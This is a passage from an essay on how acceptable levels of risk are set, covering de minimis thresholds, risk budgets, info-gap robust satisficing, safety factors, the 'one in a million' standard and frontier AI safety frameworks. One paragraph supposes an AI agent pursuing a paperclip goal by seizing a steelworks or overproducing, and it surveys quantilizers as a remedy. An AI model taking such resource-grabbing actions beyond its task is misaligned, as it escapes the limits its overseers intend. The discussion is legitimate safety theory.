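Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that such a cut-off has no place in a theory of how people ought to decide. It can lead people to ignore a certain death. If a machine is sure to kill its operator in one of two million equally likely ways, each way has a probability of 1 in 2 million, so an operator with a cut-off of 1 in a million would ignore them all. She would avoid this by adding the risks together first, but then she would have to find and estimate every tiny risk before ignoring any, and ordinary people have neither the time nor the information to do that.

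Terje Aven and Amir Seif defended the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in ...", and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Both sides may be partly right. An inspector with a week to inspect a plant has to neglect some risks, and a cut-off is a reasonable way to choose which. But those risks may still be unacceptable in total, so somebody should occasionally check the total.

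In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith proposes ignoring possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than those that are sufficiently improbable. A particular ticket winning a million-ticket lottery is improbable but not abnormal, because some ticket had to win. The two million ways in which the machine might kill are presumably equally normal, so under this rule the operator cannot dismiss them one by one. Stefánsson and Lundgren have also raised three objections to this version, and Smith has replied with some possible modifications. In safety work, the rule could lead people to ignore the causes of major accidents, which often begin with something that everyone involved would have called abnormal.

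Others still judge risks by their probability. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* supports a cut-off like Monton's, which treats very low probabilities as zero. An owner could use it to dismiss the risk from each of her ten tanks separately.

### A total budget for each person

If limits on separate sources let the total risk grow, a regulator could limit each person's total instead, perhaps to a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from all industrial sources together. Splitting a plant would then not help it meet the limit, because the ten tanks would add as much to a worker's total risk as before.

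A moral version of this idea appeared in the debate about the skiers. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggested in 2008 that the limit should apply to the risk of wronging each person, rather than the risk of wronging anyone at all. Each skier has a 6% chance of being wronged, which is below 10%, so you may shoot both, however many bullets you use. Michael Huemer replied in 2010 that the problem returns when several acts each threaten the same person. A budget deals with this by adding together the risks from those acts, provided somebody keeps track of them.

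Huemer's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose each person's limit is 1 in 1,000. An operator may expose a million people to a risk just below that, which would be expected to kill nearly a thousand of them, but may not expose a single person to a risk just above it. Spreading a danger can therefore bring it within the limit without saving anyone. If a factory's fumes give ten neighbours a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 each, a taller chimney might spread the fumes over 10,000 people, each with a risk of 1 in a million. That is perhaps fairer, but the expected number of deaths is still 0.01 a year.

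The regulator also has to decide which risks to count. Unintentional injuries killed about 1 in 2,300 Americans in 2014. If the budget covered every kind of accident, everyday risks would exceed the 1 in 10,000 limit before any plant opened. A plant might also need better valves because a neighbour rides a motorcycle to work, which seems odd. If the budget covers only industry, a person can be within her budget and still face considerable danger.

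The regulator then has to divide the risk budget among the plants. If plants take shares in the order they open, there may be nothing left for a useful and fairly safe newcomer. Equal shares avoid this but waste money. Suppose two plants expose the same people and are together allowed to cause a yearly risk of 2 in 100,000. One follows the imaginary plant's formula, and at the other each reduction costs three times as much. Equal shares of 1 in 100,000 cost £18.4 million in all. If the regulator instead allows the expensive plant 1.5 in 100,000 and the cheap one 0.5, everyone has the same protection for about £17.9 million. To find that division, she has to compare what each plant would pay to reduce risk a little further.

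Despite these faults, a budget prevents many projects that are each worthwhile on average from all endangering the same village, which a sum of expected deaths does not do.

### Choosing among acceptable options

Under a pass-fail rule, the owner may pick any design that meets the limit, including one that is needlessly expensive or leaves out a free safety measure. A chance constraint narrows the choice to the design that is "best on other grounds", so the result depends on what those grounds are. If only cost counts, she will choose a plant exactly at the limit, which will exceed it if its risk has been even slightly underestimated. She will also refuse to pay £100,000 to halve a risk of 1 in a million, even if an accident would kill 10,000 people and the change would cost only £400,000 per death prevented.

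Theorists of artificial intelligence worry about the same gap. An AI agent with the goal of making at least 100 paperclips could buy some wire, but it could also take over a steelworks, and the goal gives it no reason to prefer the wire. Killian, in an online comment, suggests an agent that maximises the probability of reaching a set level. Such an agent might make millions of spare paperclips in case it had miscounted. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", proposed in 2016, starts from a range of ordinary actions, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and picks at random from, say, the best 10%. An action that is very rare in the original range therefore remains unlikely. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for a range instead of a minimum. A designer might ask for at least a 90% chance of one event and at most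 a 1% chance of another, and the agent adjusts its aims at each step to keep the whole plan within the range. An extreme action may still fit if the designer did not measure its side effects.

A regulator can close the gap at a plant by specifying how owners must choose among designs that meet the limit. If they must choose the design with the lowest risk, the rule is safety maximisation again. If they must maximise expected utility, with deaths included, the limit affects their choice only where it requires a lower risk than the calculation would. With each death valued at £2 million, the limit raises spending at the plant with 100 people but makes no difference at one with 100,000.

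## Satisficing when the probabilities are unknown

An owner whose plant only just meets its risk limit needs to know how far she can trust her estimate of the risk. She may have no idea how likely the estimate is to be wrong by a factor of two or twenty.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this kind of ignorance with two urns. One contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People offered a prize for drawing a red ball usually prefer to draw from the first urn. The owner is more like someone drawing from the second.

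Robust satisficing is a rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. The decision-maker fixes the outcome she must achieve, then chooses the option that would still achieve it despite the most error in her estimates. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the rule as part of his info-gap decision theory. The gap is between what a person knows and what she would need to know to evaluate her options.

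### Choosing a college

A student with several college offers could list everything she cares about, give each item a weight, score each college from 1 to 10 on each item, and choose the college with the highest weighted total. But the scores are guesses, and so are the weights, because she is seventeen and her interests may change. She also has no basis for estimating the probability that she will get on with her roommate.

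Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, suggest that a student choosing a college ask which one would still be satisfactory if her estimates were badly wrong. Suppose she wants to study field biology and needs at least one suitable biologist. Brown has three and Swarthmore has one, so Brown would still meet her need if two of them left, while Swarthmore can't lose any. Brown also has strong programmes in music and molecular biology in case her interests change. She can choose Brown for these reasons, even if Swarthmore has the higher total expected utility, without estimating the probability that anyone will leave.

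Schwartz and colleagues argue that unlimited computing power would not help the student, because nobody can specify the probabilities she would need. They therefore regard robust satisficing as a standard of rationality, unlike Simon's satisficing, which makes allowance for people's limited mental capacity. They accept that robust satisficing would be only a sensible shortcut if she could find the probabilities with enough time and effort, and that people will disagree about which decisions allow this.

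The philosopher John Broome recommends using one's best guesses at the probabilities and maximising expected value anyway. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes the worry behind robust methods that the best option under one guess may be catastrophic under others that the evidence does not exclude. A maximiser could average over all the guesses, but would then need a probability for each.

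### How two options can change places

Ben-Haim defines the robustness of an option q as

α̂(q, r) = the largest α such that R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α, ũ)

Here u is the quantity the decision-maker is unsure about, and ũ is her best estimate of it. The number α measures how wrong the estimate might be, and U(α, ũ) is the set of values of u within that error of ũ. R(q, u) is the result of choosing q when the true value is u, and r is the worst result she can accept.

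Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, applies the definition to an animal that has found food and could move to another patch. Suppose it expects 100 units of energy if it stays, and 130 units minus 20 for the journey if it moves. If both estimates of food may be too high by up to a fraction α, staying yields at least 100(1 − α) and moving at least 130(1 − α) − 20. Setting each minimum equal to the energy the animal needs and solving for α gives the largest error it can tolerate under that option.

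| Energy needed | Error tolerated if it stays | Error tolerated if it moves |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 46% |
| 67 | 33% | 33% |
| 90 | 10% | 15% |
| 105 | Cannot meet the need | 4% |

Moving has the better expected result, 110 units against 100, so an animal that maximised its estimated energy would always move. A robust satisficer that needs 50 units should stay, and one that needs 90 should move. Ben-Haim and Cogan point out that in every calculation of this kind, robustness falls as the requirement rises. An animal that requires 110 units has no margin for error, and neither does a person who insists on the best result she estimates.

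Ben-Haim's *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012) describes a similar choice between technologies, the "innovation dilemma", in which an innovation looks better than current practice but is much less well understood. Suppose engineers estimate the plant's yearly risk at 1 in 10 million with a familiar design and 1 in 100 million with a new one. The owner treats a thousandfold error about the new design as comparable to a tenfold error about the familiar one. Under a limit of 1 in a million, the familiar design tolerates a tenfold error, but the new one tolerates only a hundredfold error, less than the comparable thousandfold, so she chooses the familiar design. If the regulator tightens the limit to 1 in 10 million, the familiar design has no margin for error and the new one still tolerates a tenfold error, so she switches.

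The switch depends on which errors she decides are comparable. If she had treated a tenfold error as equally serious for both designs, the new one would have ranked higher under either limit. Ben-Haim (2010) denies that his method assumes any probabilities, since the set U(α, ũ) does not specify which of its members are likely. That is true of each design separately, but it is hard to see why she would treat a thousandfold error in the new design as comparable to a tenfold error in the other unless she thought large errors more likely with the new one.

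The student faces the same problem if Brown's three biologists are about to retire and Swarthmore's one has just arrived. Mogensen and Thorstad similarly suspect that a rule favouring whatever works in the widest range of possible futures needs a measure that behaves much like a probability to compare the sizes of those ranges.

### Robustness at the plant

Suppose the plant's true yearly risk is k times the figure from the formula, or k × 0.001 × e^(−x). The plant then meets the limit of 1 in a million as long as k is no more than 0.001 × e^x. Spending £6.91 million makes this maximum 1, which leaves no room for the formula to underestimate the risk. Each further £2.30 million multiplies the maximum by ten.

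The last column of the table is for a different mistake, where the formula is right about the accidents it covers but omits a cause, such as an earthquake, that the safety measures do not affect.

| Safety spending | Factor by which the formula may understate the risk | Largest omitted risk the plant can tolerate, per million per year |
|---|---|---|
| £6.91 million | 1 | 0 |
| £9.21 million | 10 | 0.9 |
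| £11.51 million | 100 | 0.99 |
| £13.82 million | 1,000 | 0.999 |

Whichever mistake an owner has in mind, the most robust plant is the one with the lowest estimated risk, so maximising robustness is the same rule as maximising safety, and an owner who follows it never stops spending. If the mistake is an omitted cause, such as earthquakes, further spending soon adds almost no robustness, because reducing other dangers cannot keep the plant within the limit when the earthquake risk alone is above 1 in a million.

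The satisficer can stop spending if she adds a second requirement. With a budget of £10 million, she would spend all of it, and the risk would then stay within her limit even if the formula understated it by a factor of 22. Without a budget, she has to set the margin for error directly. Ben-Haim acknowledges this when he asks how robust is robust enough, and he leaves the answer to value judgement. The satisficer therefore needs one aspiration level for the risk and another for the error she wants to be able to tolerate.

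At this plant, the two levels are interchangeable. A limit of 1 in a million with a tenfold margin costs £9.21 million, the same as a limit of 1 in 10 million with no margin. If a regulator has already made her limit stricter to allow for bad estimates, and the owner then adds a margin, both adjustments protect against the same mistake.

An ordinary threshold lets the owner refuse the free valve, even though it halves the risk. If she maximises robustness instead, she must accept the valve, because halving the risk doubles the error the plant can tolerate. If she requires only a fixed margin, she may still refuse it once she has reached that margin.

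An expected-utility maximiser would allow for error in the formula by averaging over the possible errors. If she thinks the formula is equally likely to be right or to understate the risk tenfold, the average factor is 5.5, and the best amount to spend rises from £2.30 million to £4.01 million. She needs a probability for each size of error, and if these probabilities fall too slowly as the errors get larger, the average is infinite.

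### Safety factors

Engineers set safety margins by convention long before anyone wrote down a theory of robustness. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) begins with the advice to drive at least three seconds behind the car in front. Two seconds would leave too little room for slow reactions, and four would add more safety than drivers need. Clausen and Cantwell call this "satisficing with respect to safety".

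In structural design, an engineer multiplies the load by one factor, divides the strength by another, and checks that the reduced strength exceeds the increased load. If a beam must carry 10 tonnes and the factors are 1.5 for load and 1.2 for strength, it needs a strength of at least 18 tonnes. Engineers usually start from cautious figures, such as a load that only 5% of loads exceed.

To set a reference dose for people, toxicologists start from the highest dose that had no observed harmful effect on animals. They commonly divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some humans are more sensitive than others. If the starting dose in mice is 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the reference dose for people is 1 milligram per kilogram. Toxicologists may divide again if the animal study was short or missed some possible effects.

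A safety factor gives the designer a stopping point without requiring any probabilities. But it can suggest more confidence than the evidence supports. In an invented example from Clausen and Cantwell, rats show no blindness at 4 milligrams per kilogram, so a factor of 10 sets the supposedly safe human dose at 0.4 milligrams per kilogram. A statistical analysis of the same data can only place the highest harmless human dose between about 0.15 and 33 milligrams per kilogram. The supposedly safe dose could therefore be more than twice the highest harmless one.

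Some factors have a better justification than their users can state, because engineers adjusted them over many years in response to accidents and new research but did not record their reasons. This history of adjustment is some evidence for a factor used on thousands of beams. It is much weaker evidence for a factor applied to the risk of a rare explosion, since too few plants explode to show whether the factor was large enough.

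### Margins measured from the other options

A safety factor measures how far a design is from failure. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, propose measuring how far an option is from the worst alternative. For each possible state of the world, the decision-maker subtracts the worst option's result from the result of the option she is considering. She then chooses the option whose smallest difference across states is largest.

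In their example, a group of hunters is running from a bear towards a bend, and the road beyond it may be wet or dry. A hunter only has to outrun the slowest of the others.

| Pace | Distance on a wet road | Distance on a dry road | Smallest margin if nobody can jog | Smallest margin if jogging is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hustle | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Jog | 2 | 2 | Not available | 0 |

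Sprinting and hustling rank equally until jogging is added as an option. Hustling then ranks higher, even though jogging is worse than hustling on either road. Shoppers behave similarly. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung cite, 36% of people chose a good pen over $6, but 46% of another group chose the good pen when they were also offered an inferior one.

Despite its name, the rule is a poor guide to industrial safety. The hunter survives because the bear catches somebody else, but an employer's rejection of a more dangerous design does not make the chosen one any safer for workers. A supplier could also improve a valve's score by adding a worse valve to the catalogue.

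Judging a policy by how far it falls short of the best option also causes problems. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, test policies in many simulated futures and call a policy robust if it seldom does much worse than the best one available. Mogensen and Thorstad object that a catastrophe is just as bad if nobody could have avoided it, and they prefer a standard that does not depend on the other options.

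Mogensen and Thorstad support this with an analogy to voting. Suppose that sprinklers are the best fire protection according to six risk models and gas is the best according to four. If a supplier offers two makes of sprinkler, each of which is best in three models, gas now has the most first places. An owner can avoid this by counting the models in which each system keeps the risk below 1 in a million, because adding a second make of sprinkler doesn't change the first make's count. This is a good reason to prefer a threshold to counting first places, though they acknowledge that other voting methods, with no threshold, might do better than either.

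### Sniedovich's criticism

In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich argues that info-gap theory is an old rule in new notation and that it ignores most of the uncertainty it is supposed to handle.

Under the maximin rule, which Abraham Wald proposed in 1945, people choose the option whose worst possible result is best. In Sniedovich's illustration, a stranger leaves four envelopes, each printed with the sums it might contain. Someone following maximin takes the envelope marked $201 or $202 over one that might hold $500 million, because that one might instead hold only $2.

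To prove that robust satisficing is a case of maximin, Sniedovich imagines a game against Nature. The owner chooses a design and a size of error, α. Nature then picks the most damaging error up to that size. The owner scores α if the design still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. Her maximin choice is the most robust design, paired with the largest α at which it still meets the requirement.

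Ben-Haim replies that the two rules require different information and can lead to different choices. Suppose the foraging animal's estimates could be wrong by as much as half. Under maximin it stays, because staying guarantees at least 50 units and moving only 45. But if it needs 90 units to survive, neither choice guarantees them. A robust satisficer moves, because moving provides 90 units even if the estimates are wrong by up to 15%, while staying does so only for errors of up to 10%. Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe either rule's choices in terms of the other by attributing suitable beliefs to the chooser. The proof and the reply are therefore compatible, and whether the rule was new has little practical importance.

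The objection about uncertainty matters more. Robust satisficing is meant for people whose estimates are very poor, yet it ranks options by how far such an estimate can be wrong before they first fail. Suppose the owner's best guess is that a machine will vibrate ten times a second. Design A is satisfactory at any rate from 7 to 13, and design B is satisfactory at every rate except those between 8 and 8.5. A tolerates an error of 3 and B an error of only 1.5, so an owner following the rule would choose A. If ten is little better than a guess, B is surely the better choice, because it fails only within a narrow range.

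Ben-Haim answers that the sets U(α, ũ) usually expand without limit, and that the method measures how wrong the estimate can be without assuming that it is right. This does not help with the vibrating machine, because a design's score is fixed at its first failure, however far the sets expand beyond it.

The objection has less force at the plant. If the formula understates the risk by enough to put the plant over its limit, any larger understatement does too, so there are no safe values further out to overlook. Extra spending then raises the chance of meeting the limit whatever the probabilities of the different errors, as long as the new equipment doesn't make the formula less reliable. Ben-Haim has proved several theorems giving conditions under which greater robustness means a greater probability of success.

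Users of the method therefore need to show that their own problem is of this kind. In a 2013 review quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), Keith Hayes and colleagues similarly asked users to explain why the method should work in their particular situation, not just claim that it deals with severe uncertainty. The plant's owner could explain this for a formula that understates every risk by the same factor, but not for the earthquake her engineers left out. She would probably do better to pay for a survey of the site than for another £2.30 million of valves.

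## How an acceptable level is chosen

The owner could learn from a site survey how likely an earthquake is, but not how much earthquake risk is acceptable for her plant. The earlier calculations assumed a limit of 1 in a million. If she is to stop spending on safety once the plant meets that limit, somebody should be able to explain why it is not 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million.

### Three ways to find a number

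In their guide for the American nuclear regulator, Fischhoff and colleagues group the ways of deciding what risk is acceptable into three approaches. With professional judgement, technical experts decide what is safe enough. With "bootstrapping", officials use the risks that society has accepted in the past as a guide to which ones it should accept in future. With formal analysis, somebody models the decision and calculates the best choice, as in a cost-benefit analysis.

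At the imaginary plant, the three approaches could lead to very different limits. Engineers might ask for whatever good practice achieves at similar plants, and never state a probability. An official looking for precedents might start from the fact that accidental injuries killed about 1 in 2,300 Americans in 2014, and allow the plant to add a hundredth of that, or 1 in 230,000 a year. An analyst would set the limit at 1 in 10,000 if she valued preventing a death at £2 million, and at about 1 in 71,000 if she used the American figure of 14.2 million. Each approach requires someone to make a judgement, whether about which plants are similar, what fraction to allow, or what preventing a death is worth.

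The guide judges the approaches by seven criteria: comprehensiveness, logical soundness, practicality, openness to evaluation, political acceptability, compatibility with existing institutions, and whether people learn from using them. Doing well on all seven is hard. For example, an expert's verdict is quick, but outsiders cannot easily check it. A formal analysis states its assumptions so that critics can challenge them, but it can take years and may omit whatever the analyst cannot measure.

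Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that none of the approaches was infallible or free of values. Each concentrates on some features of a problem and neglects others, so it tends to favour particular interests and solutions. They therefore called the choice of method "a political decision with a distinct message about who should rule". They also thought that the definition of the problem often determines the answer, since an analyst who leaves closure off the list of options, for example, will never recommend it.

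These conclusions are persuasive, but a method that depends on values can still rule out bad answers. By the plant's formula, stopping at 1 in 1,000 makes sense only to someone who values preventing a death at £200,000 or less, and stopping at 1 in a million only to someone who values it at £200 million. People who disagree about the right value might still agree to reject both limits. The guide recommended using several methods together, repeating each analysis after criticism, and involving the public.

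### Starr's evidence from past behaviour

The best-known attempt at bootstrapping is a 1969 article in *Science* by the engineer Chauncey Starr, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. Starr assumed that trial and error had led society to a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure to activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity, and compared them with the benefits in dollars.

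Starr found that people accepted risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit made eight times the risk acceptable. Since ten cubed is 1,000, these rules together imply that an involuntary activity must offer ten times the benefit of a voluntary one for people to accept the same risk. Starr also suggested that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

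The biologist Joshua Lederberg attacked the method in a newspaper column in 1970, using Starr's figures for electricity. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and had treated this as a balance society accepted. He had also assumed that a catastrophe at a nuclear plant would cause 10 fatal cancers per million people. If a million people were exposed each time, a nuclear plant could have a catastrophe every two and a half years and still meet this standard, since it would cause an average of four deaths a year. Its investors would need it to last at least 30 years, so the danger to their money would limit accidents much more strictly than the danger to the public.

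Lederberg doubted the data, because nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. The permitted interval between catastrophes would be 15 months if it caused five and 125 years if it caused 500. The calculation also left out injuries to unborn children and genetic mutations. He further objected that what people spend on safer wiring and appliance upkeep reveals something about how they weigh the risks of ordinary electricity, but they cannot buy extra protection from a nuclear accident. He wrote that he was not sure where he could emigrate to escape one.

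Starr's starting assumption is doubtful too. In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and others asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. Respondents thought that most of the existing risks were too high, and they saw little connection between an activity's risks and its benefits. If they were typical, past behaviour shows what risks people have put up with, which may be higher than the risks they consider acceptable. But respondents also said they would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. This supports Starr's view that the acceptable level of risk depends on the benefit, but not his method of finding that level.

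### Whether people accept risks or only options

Fischhoff and colleagues had a deeper objection to the search for a single number. They held that acceptable-risk problems are choices between alternatives, and that no all-purpose figure can therefore express the risk that a society accepts. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People choose between options, each of which combines a risk with benefits, costs and other effects.
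2. Whether it is reasonable to choose an option depends on all its effects and on the other options available.
3. It can therefore be reasonable to accept a certain level of risk in one choice and unreasonable to accept the same level in another.
4. If a level of risk were acceptable in itself, it would be reasonable to accept it whatever the benefits and alternatives.
5. Therefore no level of risk is acceptable in itself.

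Fischhoff's later article, *Acceptable Risk: A Conceptual Proposal* (1994), illustrates the third step with drivers. The same person may take an extra risk to overtake a slow car but, on another night, wait until well after the bars have closed to drive home.

At a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the plant's owner can expect 0.05 deaths over 50 years. A further measure that cut the risk to 1 in a million would prevent 0.045 expected deaths, a benefit she values at £90,000. If the measure costs £500,000, she can reasonably accept the present risk. If the price falls to £50,000, she no longer can, even though the risk has not changed.

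A critic could deny the argument's second step and say that a small enough risk is acceptable in any circumstances. In practice this is nearly right. At 1 in a trillion a year, removing all the plant's remaining risk would be worth about a penny, so no real safety measure would be worth considering. But a regulator who relied on this reply would have to set her limit far below 1 in a million.

The argument gives a regulator no reason to avoid limits, but it does mean that she should not simply copy a limit for chemical works from food additives or dams. Setting a limit is itself a choice between options, such as 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or no limit at all. When she chooses, she can consider the benefits of chemical works and what would replace them.

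Even a limit made for one industry treats people in different situations alike. Fischhoff compares a middle-aged worker who chose to live at a plant's boundary for the cheap housing and short commute with a child at the same boundary whose parents could not afford to move away when the plant arrived. Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. The benefits can include compensation, such as money or a reduction in some other risk.

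Suppose the child's yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 and her family values it at £20 a year, or £2 million per death. If the plant supplies heat that saves the family £50 a year, it passes Fischhoff's test for her. If the family gets nothing from it, the plant fails, even at a risk of 1 in a billion.

Taken literally, the test gives everyone a veto, which Hansson had good reasons to reject. Since nobody can interview everyone exposed to a technology, Fischhoff would rely on evidence about the trade-offs that most people would accept. A technology that failed the test would not automatically be shut down, but its supporters would have to improve the trade-offs or show why it deserved an exception. These changes make the test usable, but they weaken the protection of people in unusual circumstances, who may include the child by the gate.

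### What a fixed limit is good for

Fischhoff acknowledges why so many people want a fixed level. Designers get a clear target. Regulators can settle the ethical questions once, when they set the standard, and leave technical staff to check compliance mechanically. The public gets a single figure for judging how well the regulator protects it.

A limit can also protect people who do not share in the benefits. Shrader-Frechette (2024) defends limits of 1 in a million partly for this reason, praising work in which Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson judge risks to individuals separately from the total of money and lives. A limit caps the danger to the child however much the plant's customers gain, and inspectors can enforce it without finding out what her family gets from the plant. The regulator can also set a stricter limit for neighbours than for workers, as the British regulator does.

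But this is a reason to forbid risks above the limit, and it doesn't justify letting the owner refuse a cheap valve once the risk is below it. If anything, the owner should fit the valve because the child gets nothing from the plant.

The case for letting the owner stop depends more on predictability, which matters even to critics of a single number. The 1980 guide recommends that legislation give regulators clear and predictable mandates, and that regulators build up dependable precedents. A uniform limit fits some plants poorly, but studying and arguing about each plant separately also costs money.

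Suppose the imaginary plant's formula applies to two plants, one endangering 50 people and the other 200. If each death is valued at £2 million, the best level of safety spending is £1.61 million at the smaller plant and £3.00 million at the larger. A common limit of 1 in 10,000 requires both to spend £2.30 million. Compared with the best levels, this raises the total of safety spending and expected losses by about £190,000 at the smaller plant and £310,000 at the larger. The common limit is still better if studying each plant would cost more than £250,000. But if the larger plant endangered 10,000 people, the limit would raise its total by about £94 million, and a separate study would almost certainly be worth paying for.

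A limit on risk still leaves room for dispute. If a plant's estimated risk is three times the limit, its owner has a strong reason to look for changes to the calculations that would bring the estimate down to the limit. The dispute then moves from what risk is acceptable to how large the plant's risk is, which only specialists can follow.

### Where "one in a million" came from

In 1958 Congress ruled that no food additive was safe at any dose if it caused cancer in people or animals. It later relaxed the rule for drugs given to farm animals, as long as no residue could be found in the food. In *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019), Rodricks recalls working at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when safety was in effect defined by what chemists' instruments could detect. A dangerous residue could be legal while a milder one was illegal, because the dangerous one was harder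 to detect.

The standard also kept changing as instruments improved. The FDA based its limit for aflatoxin, a cancer-causing substance produced by mould on peanuts, on the smallest amount that chemists could detect. The limit fell from 30 micrograms per kilogram to 20 in the early 1970s. By 1972 chemists could detect 2, and a limit at that level would have condemned a large part of some crops.

Rodricks and others wanted a standard based on risk. They found one in a paper by Mantel and Bryan (1961), who defined "virtual safety" as a risk of 1 in 100 million without deriving the figure. After discussions with scientists, the FDA's chief lawyer, Peter Barton Hutt, instead proposed a lifetime risk of less than 1 in a million. The FDA published this standard in a 1977 regulation on drugs for farm animals. Rodricks describes the level as "not a scientific, but rather a policy choice".

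Hutt's figure allowed a risk a hundred times higher than Mantel and Bryan's, but it was probably no less strict, because the FDA also changed the method of estimating risk. Suppose a dose gives tumours to one animal in ten. Under the linear no-threshold model, which the FDA adopted, the dose must be 100,000 times smaller to bring the risk down to 1 in a million. Mantel and Bryan used a curve on which risk falls faster and faster as the dose shrinks. On that curve, leaving aside their allowance for small samples, a dose about 21,000 times smaller is enough for 1 in 100 million. The new standard therefore permitted only about a fifth as much of the chemical as the old one. No experiment on a practical number of animals could show which estimate was right.

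The number then spread to other fields, including the clean-up of hazardous waste. In *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, Kelly (1991) describes phoning the federal officials who used the number and finding that none could document its origin.

In 1987 a federal court told the EPA to decide what level of risk from airborne vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, was acceptable, without considering cost. According to Fischhoff, the agency surveyed the risks that Americans face and the standards of other bodies, and found no fixed level that was acceptable in every case. The agency still needed numbers, and according to a report from the National Academies Press, it decided that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person, and that a margin of safety should bring the risk down to 1 in a million for as many people as possible.

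These are lifetime risks, but the imaginary plant's limit applies to each year, which makes it fifty times laxer over the plant's life. An owner who defended her limit by pointing to its long use in public health would actually be citing a much stricter standard.

An arbitrarily chosen number may still be a good one. Shrader-Frechette reports that Finkel and Johnson's research, which asked people for their own judgements, supports the level of 1 in a million. This is better evidence than habit, but it deserves some caution. Fischhoff and colleagues warned that people may have no settled preferences on new and complicated questions, and that their answers can depend on the interviewer's wording.

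### Frontier AI developers without an agreed number

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have no established limit to borrow. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published safety frameworks describing how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. Many of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A company might promise stronger safeguards once a model can help people make biological weapons. Like a rule that a tank needs a second relief valve above a certain pressure, such a threshold specifies when to act, but not how likely a disaster will be afterwards.

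Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Their standard came from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Under it, a company should state the probability and severity of harm it will accept, then use a model of the risk to work out which safeguards each sign of danger requires. If the company cannot provide those safeguards, it should pause.

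| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for combining the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often described their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without any condition an outsider could measure. Several companies judged their risk against their competitors', and some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

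The scores measure written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, and one of them, Siméon Campos, helped write the standard they applied. A low score means a framework is far from nuclear-style risk management. It does not estimate how dangerous the company's models are.

A capability threshold does not by itself limit the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a model reaches the threshold for biological weapons, and the company adds safeguards that stop 99% of attempts to misuse it. If people make 1,000 attempts a year, ten get through. If each of those has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000. With 100,000 attempts, it is nearly 1 in 10. The company has kept its promise to add safeguards in both cases, but unless the framework states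 a limit on risk, nobody can tell from it whether either risk is too high.

Comparison with competitors is a form of bootstrapping and shares the weakness of Starr's method, because it treats the present level of risk as acceptable. It can also raise that level. If each new model may be 10% more dangerous than the riskiest one available, the permitted risk can grow more than tenfold after 25 releases.

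*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and sorts the unsolved problems into three kinds: a lack of scientific agreement, conflict with established risk management, and failure to carry out what experts already agree on. It reports that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established frameworks. In the process it describes, an organisation decides during planning how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and only then estimates the risk. A company that estimates first can more easily persuade itself that whatever it finds is acceptable.

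Choosing a number for frontier AI would be harder than choosing one for a chemical works, because there is no long record of accidents to consult and a catastrophe might leave no opportunity to learn from it. Stelling and colleagues still see two advantages in stating one. Outsiders could scrutinise a level of risk that companies now set implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and they would notice if a company later relaxed it. A California law makes the need for a stated number more pressing, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. If the framework promises only to keep risk "acceptable", a court will find it hard to decide what counts as a violation.

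## British law: two thresholds with weighing between them

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing each safety measure against its cost. It sets no single level of acceptable risk for dangerous workplaces, but regulators use two fixed levels, one high and one low, to decide how much to demand. The system therefore combines thresholds with a version of expected-utility maximisation. It is usually called "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which can sound like safety maximisation if the reader overlooks the words "reasonably practicable".

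### A mine road and the test of gross disproportion

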